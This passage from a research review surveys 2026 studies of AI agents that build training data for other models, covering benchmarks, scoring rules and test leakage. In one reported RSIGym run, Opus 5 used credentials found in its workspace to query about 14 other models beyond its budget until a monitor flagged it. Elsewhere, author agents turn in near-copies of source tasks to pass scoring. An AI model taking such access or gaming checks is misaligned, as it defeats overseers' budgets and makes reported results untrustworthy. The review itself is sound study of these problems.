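In the main experiment, a strong agent improved a weaker model. Meng and colleagues also tried a setup closer to self-improvement, in which Kimi K2.6, running in Claude Code, made training data for the instruction-tuned version of Kimi K2.6. Opus 4.8 was again available to write solutions. The instruction-tuned model could already work as an agent. Without further training, it solved 33% of a fixed set of 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro.

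| Attempt | Training data | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,500 successful repair records, with a high learning rate | Stopped before evaluation |
| 2 | The same recipe, shortened to 200 steps | 8% |
| 3 | 300 short records from a different source, with the tool format repaired | 10% |
| 4 | Longer records with more steps, and gentler training | 21% |
| 5 | 10 of the untrained model's own successes | 16% |
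| 6 | One example of 39 tokens, with almost no training | 22% |
| 7 | 300 records again, with tool calls in a new format | 21% |

The score was 8% because the program that converted the records had dropped the messages containing the tools' results. The model had therefore trained on conversations in which it called a tool and got no reply. Fixing this and then using longer records with gentler training raised the score to 21%.

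In its sixth attempt, the agent changed the model as little as it could, to test whether training was doing damage regardless of the data. This checkpoint scored 22%, and the agent selected it as its best. The best score with a real dataset was 21%, so better data doesn't explain the rise from 8% to 22%.

The near-untrained checkpoint scored 22%, when it should have scored about 33%, like the original model. The gap of 11 tasks in 100 could be chance. Alternatively, the system may have run trained checkpoints less well than the original. If so, 22% is the fairer baseline, and the later datasets barely changed the score. In either case, the agent found no data that improved the model. It had used 12.3 hours and about $739 of a $2,000 budget.

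Meng, Du and colleagues (2026) tried self-improvement again with a different model in a later study, *RSIGym*. Qwen3.8-27B trained copies of itself on SkillsBench, a set of office, finance and science tasks. The agent submitted one checkpoint because it raised the score on six tasks from 0.58 to 0.75, but six tasks were too few to choose a checkpoint reliably. On all 37 tasks, the checkpoint scored 0.563, compared with 0.567 before training.

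### When the agent can change only the data

RSIBench-Data let agents choose some training settings as well as the data, so part of their success may come from the settings. One RSIGym experiment kept the training recipe and harness fixed while Claude Opus 5 worked on the data. The trained model succeeded in 6 more of 300 attempts than the base model on SWE-bench Verified, but in 5 fewer of 267 on Terminal-Bench 2.0. When the agent could also change the settings and the harness, the score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 17.67% to 50.33%.

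The small gain from data alone is hard to reconcile with the jump from 12% to 46% in RSIBench-Data, which used the same base model. One possible reason is the freedom to adjust the training settings. Another is that RSIBench-Data gave agents public collections of repair tasks to build on, whereas RSIGym required them to produce every training example during the run. The studies also used different harnesses and task samples, so the cause is uncertain.

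A second data-only run, this time without internet access, shows that a formatting mistake can hide the value of an agent's other work on the data. Opus 5 collected about 2,600 records of terminal work and trained nine checkpoints. The first several scored 3.4% to 5.6% in the agent's own tests, even as the dataset grew from 45 to 1,691 records. The agent eventually found that it had merged the model's private reasoning into the model's visible messages, which taught the model not to reason. A checkpoint trained on data that kept the reasoning separate scored 10.1% in the agent's tests, but 7.9% in the official evaluation, below the base model's 10.5%.

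In one run that failed for a different reason, Opus 5 found the credentials for its own model in its workspace and used them to send requests to about 14 models, checking that its balance didn't fall. A monitoring agent reported this, and the researchers stopped the run and excluded it. Free help like this would make an agent's data look better than its budget allowed, and no one could tell from the student's score.

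### Gains on tests the agent never sees

RSIBench-Data and RSIGym showed agents the test tasks during development, so neither establishes how well the gains carry over to new tasks. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) kept a separate set of tests hidden throughout. Its agents searched online for existing datasets instead of writing data, and had to improve a model in mathematics, science, medicine, finance and code together over five rounds.

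The average gains were small. Claude Code with Opus 5 raised the hidden scores by 2.3 points on average, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol raised them by 0.6, and a third agent lowered them by 0.3. Mathematics scores usually fell. The largest relative gain was 63%, in medicine, where a model with three billion parameters went from 23.7% to 38.5%. But that model had often failed to end its answer with the letter of an option, and part of the gain came from learning to do so. Any gain in a student's score, including the large relative gains that Luo and colleagues report, can reflect this kind of change rather than new knowledge.

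In seven of nine set-ups, the best round, judged by the scores the agent could see, came before the last. If all five rounds were equally good, this would happen by chance in 7.2 of nine set-ups on average. In 24 of 45 results, the hidden score was lower after the final round than after that best round. Like the runs in RSIBench-Data, these runs give little evidence of steady progress.

The agents also failed to adjust to the student. Wang and colleagues measured the overlap between the datasets chosen in two runs, dividing the number chosen in both by the number chosen in at least one. The overlap averaged 0.24 for two runs of the same agent and 0.07 for runs of different agents. For the same agent, it was no higher when both runs were improving the same student. If a recipe can help one model and harm another, as in *CaliMem*, agents with such fixed habits fail to use much of the information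 that training a student provides.

### Better instructions or a trained agent

In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, Kang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether changing the agents' instructions would make them better at this work. In their benchmark, Curation-Bench, an agent mainly selects existing data. It picks 10,000 of 665,000 examples that combine text and images, and a fixed process trains a model on them. The model's average score over eight tests was 28.8 before training and 37.1 after training on all 665,000 examples.

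Claude Code with Opus 4.7 made ten attempts in each session, and its best scores per session averaged 33.7. The fair comparison is the best of ten random selections, which scored 32.5. Two selection methods designed by researchers scored 33.3 and 33.2.

The agent mostly made small changes to the mix of sources, and only 27% of its attempts introduced a new kind of method. Offering it a list of strategies or summaries of research papers didn't raise its best score of 34.0. Requiring it to adapt a published method in every attempt raised the share of attempts with a new kind of method to 67% and the best score to 34.9. The winning dataset favored examples that the model predicted poorly but left out those it predicted worst, which were probably faulty.

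Another set of instructions required the agent to write down its evidence and a hypothesis before each change. The share of attempts backed by concrete evidence rose from 57% to 91%, but the average score fell from 33.7 to 32.9. Careful reasoning in an agent's notes is therefore a poor substitute for measuring the data. The scores are also limited because the agent received feedback from the same eight tests that determined its result.

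Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained the agent itself in *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*. They turned research papers and an existing evaluation platform into 281 tasks in which an agent must improve a model's performance on a particular test. They had leading models attempt the tasks, kept 324 sessions that showed sound working habits and a measurable gain, and fine-tuned two smaller models on them.

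They tested the results on PostTrainBench, where an agent has ten hours and one GPU to improve each of four base models on each of seven tests. The 35-billion-parameter agent's score rose from 13.08 to 29.95, slightly above GPT-5.5's 27.80 in the same set-up. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 36.36, and the developers' own instruction-tuned versions of the four models scored 51.14.

The share of the larger agent's attempts that improved on earlier results also rose, from 25.0% to 34.9%, compared with 20.7% for GPT-5.5. For an agent with nine billion parameters, this share fell from 15.4% to 11.7%, although its overall score doubled. It had mainly learned to get training to work at all, which it did in 24 of 28 settings, up from 10.

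Gao and colleagues' results suggest that a student's gain alone is not enough to judge a session. They filtered sessions by the agent's working habits and by whether the student improved. On a shorter version of the benchmark, the larger agent scored 53.29 after training on sessions that passed both filters, 30.66 with only the habits filter, and 26.13 with only the improvement filter. A student can improve even when the agent uses poor methods, and another agent that imitates the session learns those methods too.

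Much of what the agents learned was more about training than data. They trained all of a model's weights instead of using LoRA, correctly set the marker that ends an answer, and chose suitable existing datasets. They remained weak on competition mathematics, where few of the recorded sessions had produced a gain to learn from. Gao and colleagues used the trained agents to improve smaller models, but have not yet had an agent train its own successor.

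## AutoDataBench: judging one generated task before any training

A training run measures the value of a whole dataset, which is little help to a buyer deciding whether to pay for a single task. Companies that supply AI developers with training tasks deliver them one at a time, and the buyer accepts or returns each one before training on it. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI labs and their suppliers for the research group Epoch AI, heard typical prices of $200 to $2,000 per task. If training on 1,000 tasks raises a student model's score by five points, the average task contributes 0.005 points. To measure that contribution, a lab would have to train with and without the task and compare the scores, but chance alone moves the score on a 100-question test by about five points.

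*AutoDataBench* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores an agent on one task at a time, without any training. Like a data team, the agent studies where a model goes wrong, then writes a new task that targets the same weakness. Two other papers also use the name AutoDataBench. The May 2026 paper on Agentic Data Engineering, by a different Luo and colleagues, uses it in a figure. *AutoDataBench* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2026), also from September 2026, is a separate benchmark that scores whole datasets by training on them, as RSIBench-Data does.

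### One episode

The student is DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which Luo, Wang and colleagues call the target model because the data is meant to improve it. The source tasks come from three benchmarks: Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line and software work), Terminal-Bench-Science (scientific computing) and AutomationBench (office work across several applications). The researchers picked eight tasks from each by hand. Every task has an instruction, a working environment and a verifier.

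An episode runs as follows:

1. The student attempts a source task six times, and the researchers keep the transcripts.
2. An analyst, Claude Opus 5, reads the transcripts and lists about five behaviours that the student showed. The agent under test never sees this list.
3. That agent, called the author agent, receives the source task and the six transcripts. It has 45 minutes to write one new task in the same format, with its own verifier. It may search the web and run the student on its drafts, but it may not call any other model.
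4. The student attempts the new task six times, and the new verifier decides whether each attempt succeeded.
5. A judge, also Claude Opus 5, inspects the task for defects and searches the new transcripts for each behaviour on the hidden list. It can count a behaviour as present only if it quotes the step where the behaviour occurred.

A behaviour has to be general enough that a different task could provoke it. One example is choosing between two conflicting sources by their dates, without checking for a statement that one replaces the other. "Confused one exemption date" would be too specific. The analyst wrote 125 behaviours for the 24 tasks. Of these, 86 had caused an attempt to fail, and 20 were wrong turns the student recovered from. The other 19 were points the student always handled correctly, but where a tempting alternative would have failed the verifier.

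In one source task from AutomationBench, the student has to summarize a customer's email in a Slack channel. The student solved it in all six attempts, so it had nothing to learn from the task. Kimi K3 kept the simulated workplace and wrote a harder task, in which the student reads ten overnight emails and reports only the critical incidents still open at 7 a.m. A later email can close an incident, so the student has to decide which of two conflicting messages applies, and that decision is on the hidden list. The student solved the new task in two of six attempts.

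### How the score works

Three terms multiply to give the score of an episode:

score = gate × difficulty × quality

The gate is 1 if the task is free of eight defects, and 0 if it has any of them:

- The verifier never checks whether the result is right.
- The solver can reach the answer without doing the work.
- Nobody can solve the task.
- The task is the source task with different names and numbers.
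- The author agent copied the task or its answer from somewhere else.
- The author agent called a forbidden model.
- The delivery is not exactly one task.
- The task duplicates another one from the same run, in which case both score zero.

Difficulty is 1 if the student's pass rate is between 0.125 and 0.75, and 0 otherwise. With six attempts, the student must solve the task one to four times for it to score 1.

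Quality depends on how many of the listed behaviours the task provoked:

quality = min(1, covered / ⌈0.6N⌉)

N is the number of behaviours on the list, and the brackets mean rounding up. If the list has five behaviours, 0.6 × 5 = 3, so a task that provokes three or more gets 1, one that provokes two gets 0.67, and one that provokes a single behaviour gets 0.33. Suppose a task provokes two behaviours and has no defects. If the student solves it three times in six, the task scores 1 × 1 × 0.67 = 0.67, but if the student solves it five times in six, the task scores 0.

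If a behaviour could not have arisen, and the reason is unrelated to the task's design, the judge drops it from the count. This doesn't always lower the requirement. With four behaviours left, 0.6 × 4 = 2.4, which still rounds up to three.

### What the agents scored

Five agents each wrote two tasks for every source task, or 48 tasks per agent. In the table, a task is usable if it is in the band and has no defects. Quality is averaged over usable tasks only.

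| Author agent | In the band | Free of defects, of those in the band | Quality | Score | Cost per usable task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 21.3% | 90.0% | 0.967 | 0.184 | $11.88 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 21.3% | 100.0% | 0.833 | 0.177 | $27.69 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 14.6% | 100.0% | 0.952 | 0.139 | $10.49 |
| GLM-5.3 | 21.7% | 90.0% | 0.700 | 0.130 | $18.69 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 25.0% | 41.7% | 0.931 | 0.097 | $4.81 |

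Difficulty alone eliminated 75% to 85% of each agent's tasks. Together the five agents produced 40 usable tasks in 240 episodes.

The ranking of the agents is much less certain than the finding that their scores are low. Most episodes score close to 0 or 1, so each agent's average over 48 episodes has a standard error of about 0.05. The top and bottom agents differ by 0.087, which is only slightly larger than the standard error of that difference, about 0.07.

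The ranking of agents also changes between benchmarks. Qwen3.8-Max came first on Terminal-Bench and scored zero on AutomationBench. Luo, Wang and colleagues conclude that a data team should choose its agent separately for each domain. But each agent had only 16 episodes per benchmark. If every agent had the same one-in-six chance of writing a usable task in each episode, it would score zero on a benchmark about 5% of the time. Across 15 pairs of agent and benchmark, chance alone would produce nearly one zero on average.

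The quality scores show that usable tasks usually provoked most of the listed behaviours. Luo, Wang and colleagues infer that agents can read a model's record and aim a task at its weaknesses, but their own reading of the sessions gives a reason to doubt this. The judge often found no sign of the behaviour that an agent said it was targeting, and the agent's credit came from behaviours it had not targeted. The student may show some of these in almost any task of the kind. The paper doesn't report how many of the listed behaviours an unrelated task from the same benchmark provokes, which would be a useful baseline.

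### Near-copies as a shortcut

An agent that stays close to the source task is likely to provoke the same behaviours at a similar pass rate. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the most tasks in the band, 12 of 48, but only five of them passed the gate. Luo, Wang and colleagues attribute its low score to staying close to the source task. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was also the only agent that wrote tasks for itself as the student, but it led the next agents in the band by only two tasks, so the results don't show that a model is better at judging its own level.

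To reduce the incentive to copy, the scoring formula now gives full marks to tasks that cover at least 60% of the behaviours on the hidden list. In an early run, every task that covered the whole list was also a near-copy.

The judge was initially too lenient about copies. It passed tasks whose instructions differed from the source only in ten replaced nouns, on the grounds that they still required new work. When measured later, six of eight such tasks shared 74% to 94% of the source's words in the same order. The researchers then added a program that lists every difference between the two sets of instructions. If the judge classes every difference as a renaming, the task fails automatically. It also fails if its verifier is the old one with new names, or if a file in its reference solution is identical to the original.

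Wording shared with the original task is only a warning sign. GLM-5.3 turned a budget reconciliation into a task about collecting money from vendors and kept 62% of the words in the same order. The judge passed it because the changes added date calculations, an overriding set of limits and amounts to combine from two sources. The student had never solved the original but solved the new task in four of six attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol kept only 5.5% of the words when it replaced a quantum physics problem with one about shaping light. Both problems require finding the best setting of many numbers, and a search can easily stop at a setting that is good but not the best.

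Any system that writes tasks from existing ones or from a model's own ideas faces a version of this problem. *OS-Helix* (2026), which generates tasks for agents that operate a computer, validates its tasks and then removes those with nearly the same meaning. *Envs-FORGE* rewrites a source task to make it harder, easier or more varied, then runs a reference solution to confirm that the result works. This check is necessary because a changed instruction may no longer match its tests. However, a renamed copy of the source task would pass it too.

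### More time and the same price

Luo, Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with Kimi K3 and a 180-minute limit. The model's score rose from 0.184 to 0.541, far more than would be expected by chance.

| Benchmark | 45 minutes | 180 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| Terminal-Bench | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 0.18 | 0.62 |

The longer runs also used the model's maximum reasoning effort, while the shorter ones used the default, so the extra time may not explain all of the improvement. The researchers treat the result as evidence of the effect's direction but not its size. All the tasks in the right difficulty band now passed the gate, so Kimi K3 had not reached that difficulty by copying.

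A 180-minute episode cost $7.62, compared with $2.23 for a 45-minute one, but was about three times as likely to end in a usable task. The cost per usable task was therefore almost the same, at $12.62 for long sessions and $11.88 for short ones. For the same money, several short sessions per source task would have produced about as many usable tasks, provided that the tasks didn't duplicate one another. A buyer has to check more than five finished tasks to find a usable one at 45 minutes, but fewer than two at 180 minutes, which favors long sessions. However, these prices cover only the author agent's output, not the judge or the student's attempts, and an agent with more time can run the student more often while drafting.

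At either price, the agents are far cheaper than the human suppliers whom Barber and Denain describe. But writing a task is a small part of its total cost to a lab. Barber and Denain cite an estimate that labs spend about $2,400 on computing power per task in training, so a useless task is expensive even if it was cheap to write.

### Where the 45 minutes went

The researchers read every session and found fourteen patterns that occurred with all five agents. They did not count how often each one occurred. Eight of the patterns affected the pass rate.

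Several failures involved how agents used their time. Agents spent most of a session reading the transcripts and left work on difficulty until the last few minutes. Some kept perfecting their reference solution, and in the worst cases never saved a task. When an agent did run the student on a draft, it often drew a conclusion from one attempt, made a large change and delivered the new version without testing it, so the student's result applied only to the earlier draft.

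Slow tasks make this worse. The quantum physics task allows a solver five hours, so an author with 45 minutes may not see one complete attempt at a similar task. GPT-5.6 Sol's replacement task has a limit of 20 minutes. A low score on a slow benchmark can therefore reflect the author's 45-minute limit as much as the agent's skill.

Other mistakes changed what the student had to work out. An agent would add a condition that made the task difficult, then explain it in the instruction to be fair, which left the student with nothing to discover. Agents also treated gaps in the source instructions as faults and filled them, even though the difficulty came from those gaps. To make a task harder, they tended to add steps and tighten tolerances instead of requiring the student to judge between plausible options.

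A difficulty forecast would help an author who has no time to run the student. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) argues for such forecasts but calls the field underdeveloped. It also warns that a standard accuracy measure can stay high even when the difficulty estimates are poor.

### How much six attempts can tell

Six attempts give a rough estimate of a pass rate. If the attempts are independent, the chance of one to four successes is:

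| True pass rate | Chance of landing in the band |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 11% |
| 0.125 | 55% |
| 0.5 | 88% |
| 0.75 | 47% |
| 0.9 | 11% |

A task with a true pass rate of 0.9 therefore has about an 11% chance of being accepted, and an ideal task, with a pass rate of 0.5, has a 12% chance of being rejected. A task with a true pass rate of 0.75 is more likely to be rejected than accepted, even though that rate is inside the band.

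These errors matter more when good tasks are rare. Suppose 15 of 100 tasks have a true pass rate of 0.5 and the other 85 have a true pass rate of 0.9. About 13 of the good tasks and 10 of the easy ones would fall in the band. The total of 23 is close to what the agents achieved, but more than two-fifths of those 23 would be too easy. The real proportion is probably lower, because a task that the student always or never solves can't enter the band by luck.

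Six failures in a row are also weak evidence that a task is impossible. *REIN* (2026), a method for training models to abstain when they are unreliable, notes more generally that a group of attempts without successes doesn't imply a pass rate of zero. After six failures, the true rate could be as high as 39% by the usual 95% confidence bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/6). With the 16 attempts that *REIN* uses in training, the bound falls to 17%. Sixteen attempts would also reduce the two errors above from 11% to 7% and from 12% to 1%, but would take nearly three times as much compute.

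The harm from a wrongly accepted task depends on how the student will train. *ThinkPrior* (2026) shows that under GRPO the expected strength of the training signal is proportional to the chance that a group of attempts contains both successes and failures. With groups of eight, that chance is 57% at a pass rate of 0.9, so the task still has some value. The chance is 66% at pass rates of both 0.125 and 0.875, yet the band includes only 0.125. Excluding the easier task makes sense if the student is expected to improve, since that task will stop being useful sooner. *DARE* (2026) provides some evidence that better difficulty estimates help, since methods with more accurate estimates needed fewer training steps than random selection or a judge's guess.

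Commercial buyers accept harder tasks than AutoDataBench does. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2% or 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. AutoDataBench would reject a task with a 2% pass rate 89% of the time. One supplier's founder pointed out that a task with a zero pass rate may be impossible, but another interviewee suggested including some of these tasks anyway, since they can become learnable after some training. Buyers might therefore have accepted some of the agents' tasks that AutoDataBench rejected for difficulty.

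### One judge, and a verifier written by the author

Claude Opus 5 both writes the hidden list and decides whether a task meets it, so a weakness it overlooks when writing the list will also be missed in the judging. None of the five author agents is a Claude model, which at least removes the risk that the judge favors its own work. Luo, Wang and colleagues don't compare the judge's verdicts with those of human experts, and its leniency towards near-copies shows that such a comparison would be worthwhile.

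Measuring difficulty requires no judge, but it depends on a verifier that the author agent wrote. The eight defects include a verifier that accepts wrong answers and a task that nobody can solve, but not a verifier that rejects some correct answers. Suppose that the student always solves a task, but the verifier accepts only one of two valid output formats, which the student uses half the time. The recorded pass rate would be about 0.5, in the middle of the band, and training on the task would teach the student to prefer the accepted format. A verifier that fails at random could also produce a pass rate within the band.

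*CodeMidas* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) checks for both faults. Its pipeline removes a working feature from an open-source program and asks the student to rebuild it. The pipeline runs the tests in six fresh copies of the environment. The tests must fail in the two copies without the feature and pass in the four with the original code, which exposes unstable tests. Then an agent attempts the task four times, and a reviewer looks for correct solutions that failed and wrong ones that passed. Another agent searches the environment for leaked answers. Repeated runs like these would be simple to add to AutoDataBench.

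The source tasks are another limit. There are only 24, and the researchers chose them by hand, excluding any whose environment would not run on their machines. They advise reading the results for each benchmark as estimates for the eight tasks taken from it, not for the whole benchmark.

### Does an accepted task improve the student?

AutoDataBench assumes that a task that exposes a weakness will help fix it. Luo, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested this assumption. A student may train on a difficult decision and learn only how to handle that one case.

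The closest evidence that checking individual tasks helps comes from Ye and colleagues, who trained Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 model on 5,545 accepted tasks. Its pass rate rose from 10.0% to 21.7% on DeepSWE, a test of software repair, and from 63.7% to 72.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. In a separate comparison, a model trained on 3,000 randomly chosen accepted tasks scored higher on all three tests used than one trained on about 8,000 tasks made without cleaning and filtering.

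That comparison removed all the acceptance checks at once, so it supports them as a group but can't show how much the difficulty filter contributed. Ye and colleagues also measured difficulty on a leading model that was not necessarily the student. They had no list of behaviours to cover, so their result is not evidence for or against AutoDataBench's quality term.

Yuan and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi-3 to predict how a student model would score after training on the data they had generated, before each training run except the first. When the student was a document-retrieval model, GPT-5.6 Sol's forecasts were off by an average of 0.64 points and Kimi-3's by 1.55. But the agents had seen the earlier scores, and repeating the last one might have been nearly as accurate. In four of six cases, the best score in a run with forecasts was below the average best score of runs without them.

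The same study shows that the score after training is also an imperfect standard. All seven agents beat a random selection of data on the retrieval tests whose results they could see, averaging 36.2 to 40.5 against 34.4. On hidden retrieval tests, they all did worse than the random selection, averaging 26.2 to 30.2 against 31.1. GPT-5.6 Sol had the best average on the visible tests and the worst on the hidden ones. To validate AutoDataBench, researchers would need to train some copies of the same student on accepted tasks and others on an equal number of rejected tasks, then compare them on tasks that the author agents had never seen.

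## Cura 1T, AutoSynthData and CurateEvo: turning a model's failures into training data

AutoDataBench checks whether a new task exposes a known weakness, but never trains the student on it. Several systems from the second half of 2026 also train the model. They test it, collect its failures, look for the causes and make examples that address those causes. Then they mix these examples with older data, retrain the model and test it again. *SENTINEL* (2026) notes that earlier methods for generating tool-use tasks start from recorded actions or an environment's rules rather than from weaknesses the agent shows during training.

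Building training data from a model's failures carries two risks. Training on a narrow weakness can make the model worse at things it could already do, a problem researchers call forgetting. And if the failures come from questions later used to measure progress, information about the test leaks into the training data, even if the agent never copies a question.

### Cura 1T: a loop for medical skills

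Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Cura 1T*, describe a medical model that the company Actava AI built from Kimi-K2.6, which has one trillion parameters. It has to answer patients and clinicians, solve expert medical questions, and work with electronic health records. An agent ran a separate loop for each skill that needed improvement. A round has five stages:

1. The agent plans the target behavior, the data recipe and the measure of success, and a person approves the plan.
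2. The agent fine-tunes the model on the new data as a cheap check that the data is sound and moves the score the right way. Reinforcement learning and self-distillation follow.
3. The agent runs the benchmarks and collects the failed attempts.
4. It sorts the failures by cause, writes examples for each cause and builds the next mixture.
5. A person inspects the new data and the model, then decides whether to keep the round, revert it, refine it further or deploy the model.

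In self-distillation, the model writes an answer, and a teacher with extra information, such as a corrected explanation, assigns its own probability to each word. Training moves the model's probabilities toward the teacher's, so the model learns from its own wording. This matters because Chen and colleagues found that training the model to copy another model's long medical reasoning damaged its ability to reason.

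The agent chooses the type of new example based on why the model failed. For a faulty reasoning step, it gets a corrected explanation from a leading model and writes new cases that need the same step in other clinical settings. For a missing fact, it retrieves documents and writes questions that the model must answer from memory. For poor behavior, such as leaving out necessary advice, it writes cases that call for the right behavior, guided by a rubric or a model answer. It also adds a small set of examples of things the model already does well, called retention anchors, to protect those skills.

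To build a mixture, the agent merges these examples, removes duplicates, limits the size of the set and adjusts the weights of its parts. It then changes one thing at a time. If the model forgets something, the agent adds anchors. If a failure persists because too few examples address it, the agent adds more, and if some examples dilute the target behavior, it removes them. Chen and colleagues don't report the proportions, so other developers can't learn from the paper how many anchors are enough.

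### One failure and two diagnoses

One question in MedXpertQA, a test of expert medical knowledge, asks which of several patients with an early form of breast cancer would benefit most from radiotherapy. The base model chose a patient with a positive margin, meaning cancer cells at the edge of the tissue removed in surgery, and reasoned that this patient had the highest risk of recurrence. The correct choice is a patient with a small, high-grade tumor and a clean margin, because a positive margin calls for more surgery, which radiotherapy can't replace.

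The agent first treated MedXpertQA failures as reasoning errors and wrote new cases with corrected reasoning. After two rounds, the model still chose the same wrong patient, and its overall test score was below the base model's. In the third round, the agent supplied missing medical knowledge and added anchors. The model then chose correctly and explained that radiotherapy alone doesn't rescue a patient with a positive margin.

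The paper doesn't include the new training examples. An example that fits its description might present a different patient with a positive margin, ask for the next step, and use a retrieved guideline to explain why that step is more surgery.

| Round | Change to the data | MedXpertQA score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | | 0.569 | |
| 1 | Corrected reasoning | 0.541 | Reverted |
| 2 | More corrected reasoning | 0.545 | Reverted |
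| 3 | Medical knowledge and anchors | 0.603 | Kept |
| 4 | Rebalanced anchors | 0.636 | Kept |
| 5 | Capped mixture | 0.440 | Reverted |

The third round changed both the knowledge and the anchors, so the table can't show how much each contributed to the gain. The fifth round failed because the model's reasoning often ran so long that it never reached an answer.

*Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* (2026) gives a more exact procedure for turning a failure into a new example. Its system writes new data when a search for better prompts stalls, and divides a fixed number of generation attempts among the types of failure according to how common they are. For example, if 30 failures fell into three types of 17, 9 and 4, those types would get 6, 3 and 1 of 10 attempts. The generator receives the failed example, the feedback on it, the full record of the failed attempt, a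 description of the failure type and an instruction on what to change. A second agent then checks whether the new example and its reference answer are valid, and whether the example matches the failure type.

These checks don't test whether the diagnosis is right. A new example can have a correct answer and match its failure type but still not help the model, because the failure had a different cause. This may have happened in Cura's first two rounds on MedXpertQA.

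### Reverted rounds and competing skills

Across four benchmarks, reviewers reverted 5 of Cura's 12 rounds, so its progress was as uneven as that of the agents in RSIBench-Data. Human judgment mattered in one reversal on HealthBench, where physicians wrote the rubrics. The base model had lost credit there mostly by leaving out required points. The first round raised its score from 0.503 to 0.601 on the Professional version and from 0.222 to 0.332 on the Hard version. A rule based only on the average score would have kept that round, but reviewers reverted it.

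The reviewer reverted the first round because scores on the paper's "degraded subset" had fallen by 0.252 and 0.508. A fall was certain if that subset contains only questions that got worse, and the paper doesn't give the subset's size or its score after the next round. But the model did get worse on at least one question. The base model gave the correct billing code for sciatica with no side specified, M54.30, but after the first round it gave M54.3, which is incomplete. For the second round, the agent removed boilerplate from the data, added cleaner examples and shortened the training. The scores rose to 0.634 and 0.372, and the reviewer kept the round.

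On MedAgentBench, which tests work in health records, the base model often interpreted a request correctly but left out a required field or used a wrong code. Two rounds of new data raised the score from 0.847 to 0.967. A third round raised it to 0.973 by fixing a bug in the test setup, not by improving the data. On AgentClinic, a simulated clinic, the base model diagnosed patients too early. Training on isolated explanations failed, but training on whole consultations, with anchors, raised the score from 0.754 to 0.807.

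After the separate loops, Chen and colleagues trained one model on the combined data.

| Benchmark | Base model | Best kept round | Released model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedAgentBench | 0.847 | 0.973 | 0.940 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.503 | 0.634 | 0.662 |
| HealthBench Hard | 0.222 | 0.372 | 0.368 |
| MedXpertQA | 0.569 | 0.636 | 0.655 |
| AgentClinic | 0.754 | 0.807 | 0.796 |

Combining the skills lowered the score by 3.3 points on MedAgentBench and 1.1 on AgentClinic, but raised it by 2.8 on HealthBench Professional and 1.9 on MedXpertQA. The released model beat the base model on every benchmark in the table. Chen and colleagues also report that it kept the base model's performance on tests of mathematics, science and general tool use that were not used in the loops. This is good evidence against widespread forgetting, but it doesn't show that the anchors prevented it, because Chen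 and colleagues did not retrain the model without them. Doing so would have been too expensive for such a large model.

### Leakage from diagnosis into the test

The medical scores are weaker evidence. Chen and colleagues kept the benchmark questions out of the training data, but they used the same benchmarks to find the failures, choose which rounds to keep and compute the final scores.

The released model gained 8.6 percentage points on MedXpertQA, and choosing the best round by luck can explain very little of that. The benchmark has 4,450 questions, so the standard error of a score is about 0.7 points, and picking the best of five equally good rounds would add about 0.8 points by chance.

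The larger concern is that the agent read the model's wrong answers and wrote lessons on whatever was missing. How to treat a positive margin is real medical knowledge, but a new exam would require many other facts that the agent had no reason to teach. One HealthBench question asks what medication "EROSTIN 10MG" is. The base model replied that it couldn't identify the drug from the brand name alone, and after the first round it correctly named the active ingredient, ebastine. The score doesn't show whether the base model already knew this and training made it more willing to answer, or whether the new data contained the fact, in which case the agent had taught the answer to a test question.

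Leakage also affects the comparison with other models. Cura 1T led Claude Opus 4.8 by 0.003 on MedAgentBench and 0.002 on AgentClinic, or roughly one case on each. Cura 1T's training had targeted its failures on these same benchmarks, so these small leads are poor evidence that it is the better medical model. A fairer design would use one part of each benchmark to find the model's failures and the other to compute its final score, as Luo, Ru and colleagues did in their work on Agentic Data Engineering.

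### AutoSynthData: failures paired with a teacher's successes

*AutoSynthData* (Esakkiraja, 2026) presents a method from the software company ServiceNow for generating training data for enterprise agents. According to SnipVote's *ServiceNow CoreAI builds AutoSynthData to turn agent failures into training tasks* (2026), an AI-written summary of the company's post, the method uses an agent's failures and a stronger teacher model's successful attempts to generate new tasks, with verifiers, for the same software environment. As the agent improves, the process can target the failures that remain.

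A teacher's success is useful because it shows that the task can be solved in its environment. *SENTINEL* describes a related method, Trajectory2Task, that first builds a valid sequence of actions and then turns it into a user's request. Suppose a student closes a support ticket without notifying the customer, while the teacher notifies the customer first. A new task could involve a different ticket, and its verifier could check the records for both the notice and the closure.

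If the teacher also fails, there is no success to learn from, so the hardest weaknesses may produce no tasks. A verifier modeled too closely on the teacher's actions could reject other valid solutions. Because the new tasks use the same environment, a higher score there could mean that the agent has learned details specific to that environment. A convincing test would use tasks kept out of both the diagnosis and the generation, including some in another environment. SnipVote's summary describes the design but gives no acceptance rates, training gains or scores on unseen tasks, so it is not evidence that the method works.

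### CurateEvo: rewriting the program that prepares the data

In *CURATEEVO* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an agent rewrites the program that prepares the training data instead of writing the examples directly. The program turns a fixed collection of recorded agent sessions into examples for supervised fine-tuning, tasks for reinforcement learning and a memory bank of notes that the trained model can look up while it works.

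The agent, which runs on GPT-5.4, may edit only this program. The recorded sessions, the base model, the training method and the test environments stay the same. The program can select examples from the recordings and call language models to write additional ones.

The agent goes through the following steps three times:

1. Run the program and train a new copy of Qwen3-4B on the result. Every round starts from the original model, so damage from one dataset doesn't carry over in the weights.
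2. Test the trained model on a development set, which is a tenth of the recorded sessions.
3. Read the failures and look for recurring causes, such as choosing the wrong tool or recovering badly from an error.
4. Revise the program to add examples for those causes, remove misleading examples and repair weak ones.
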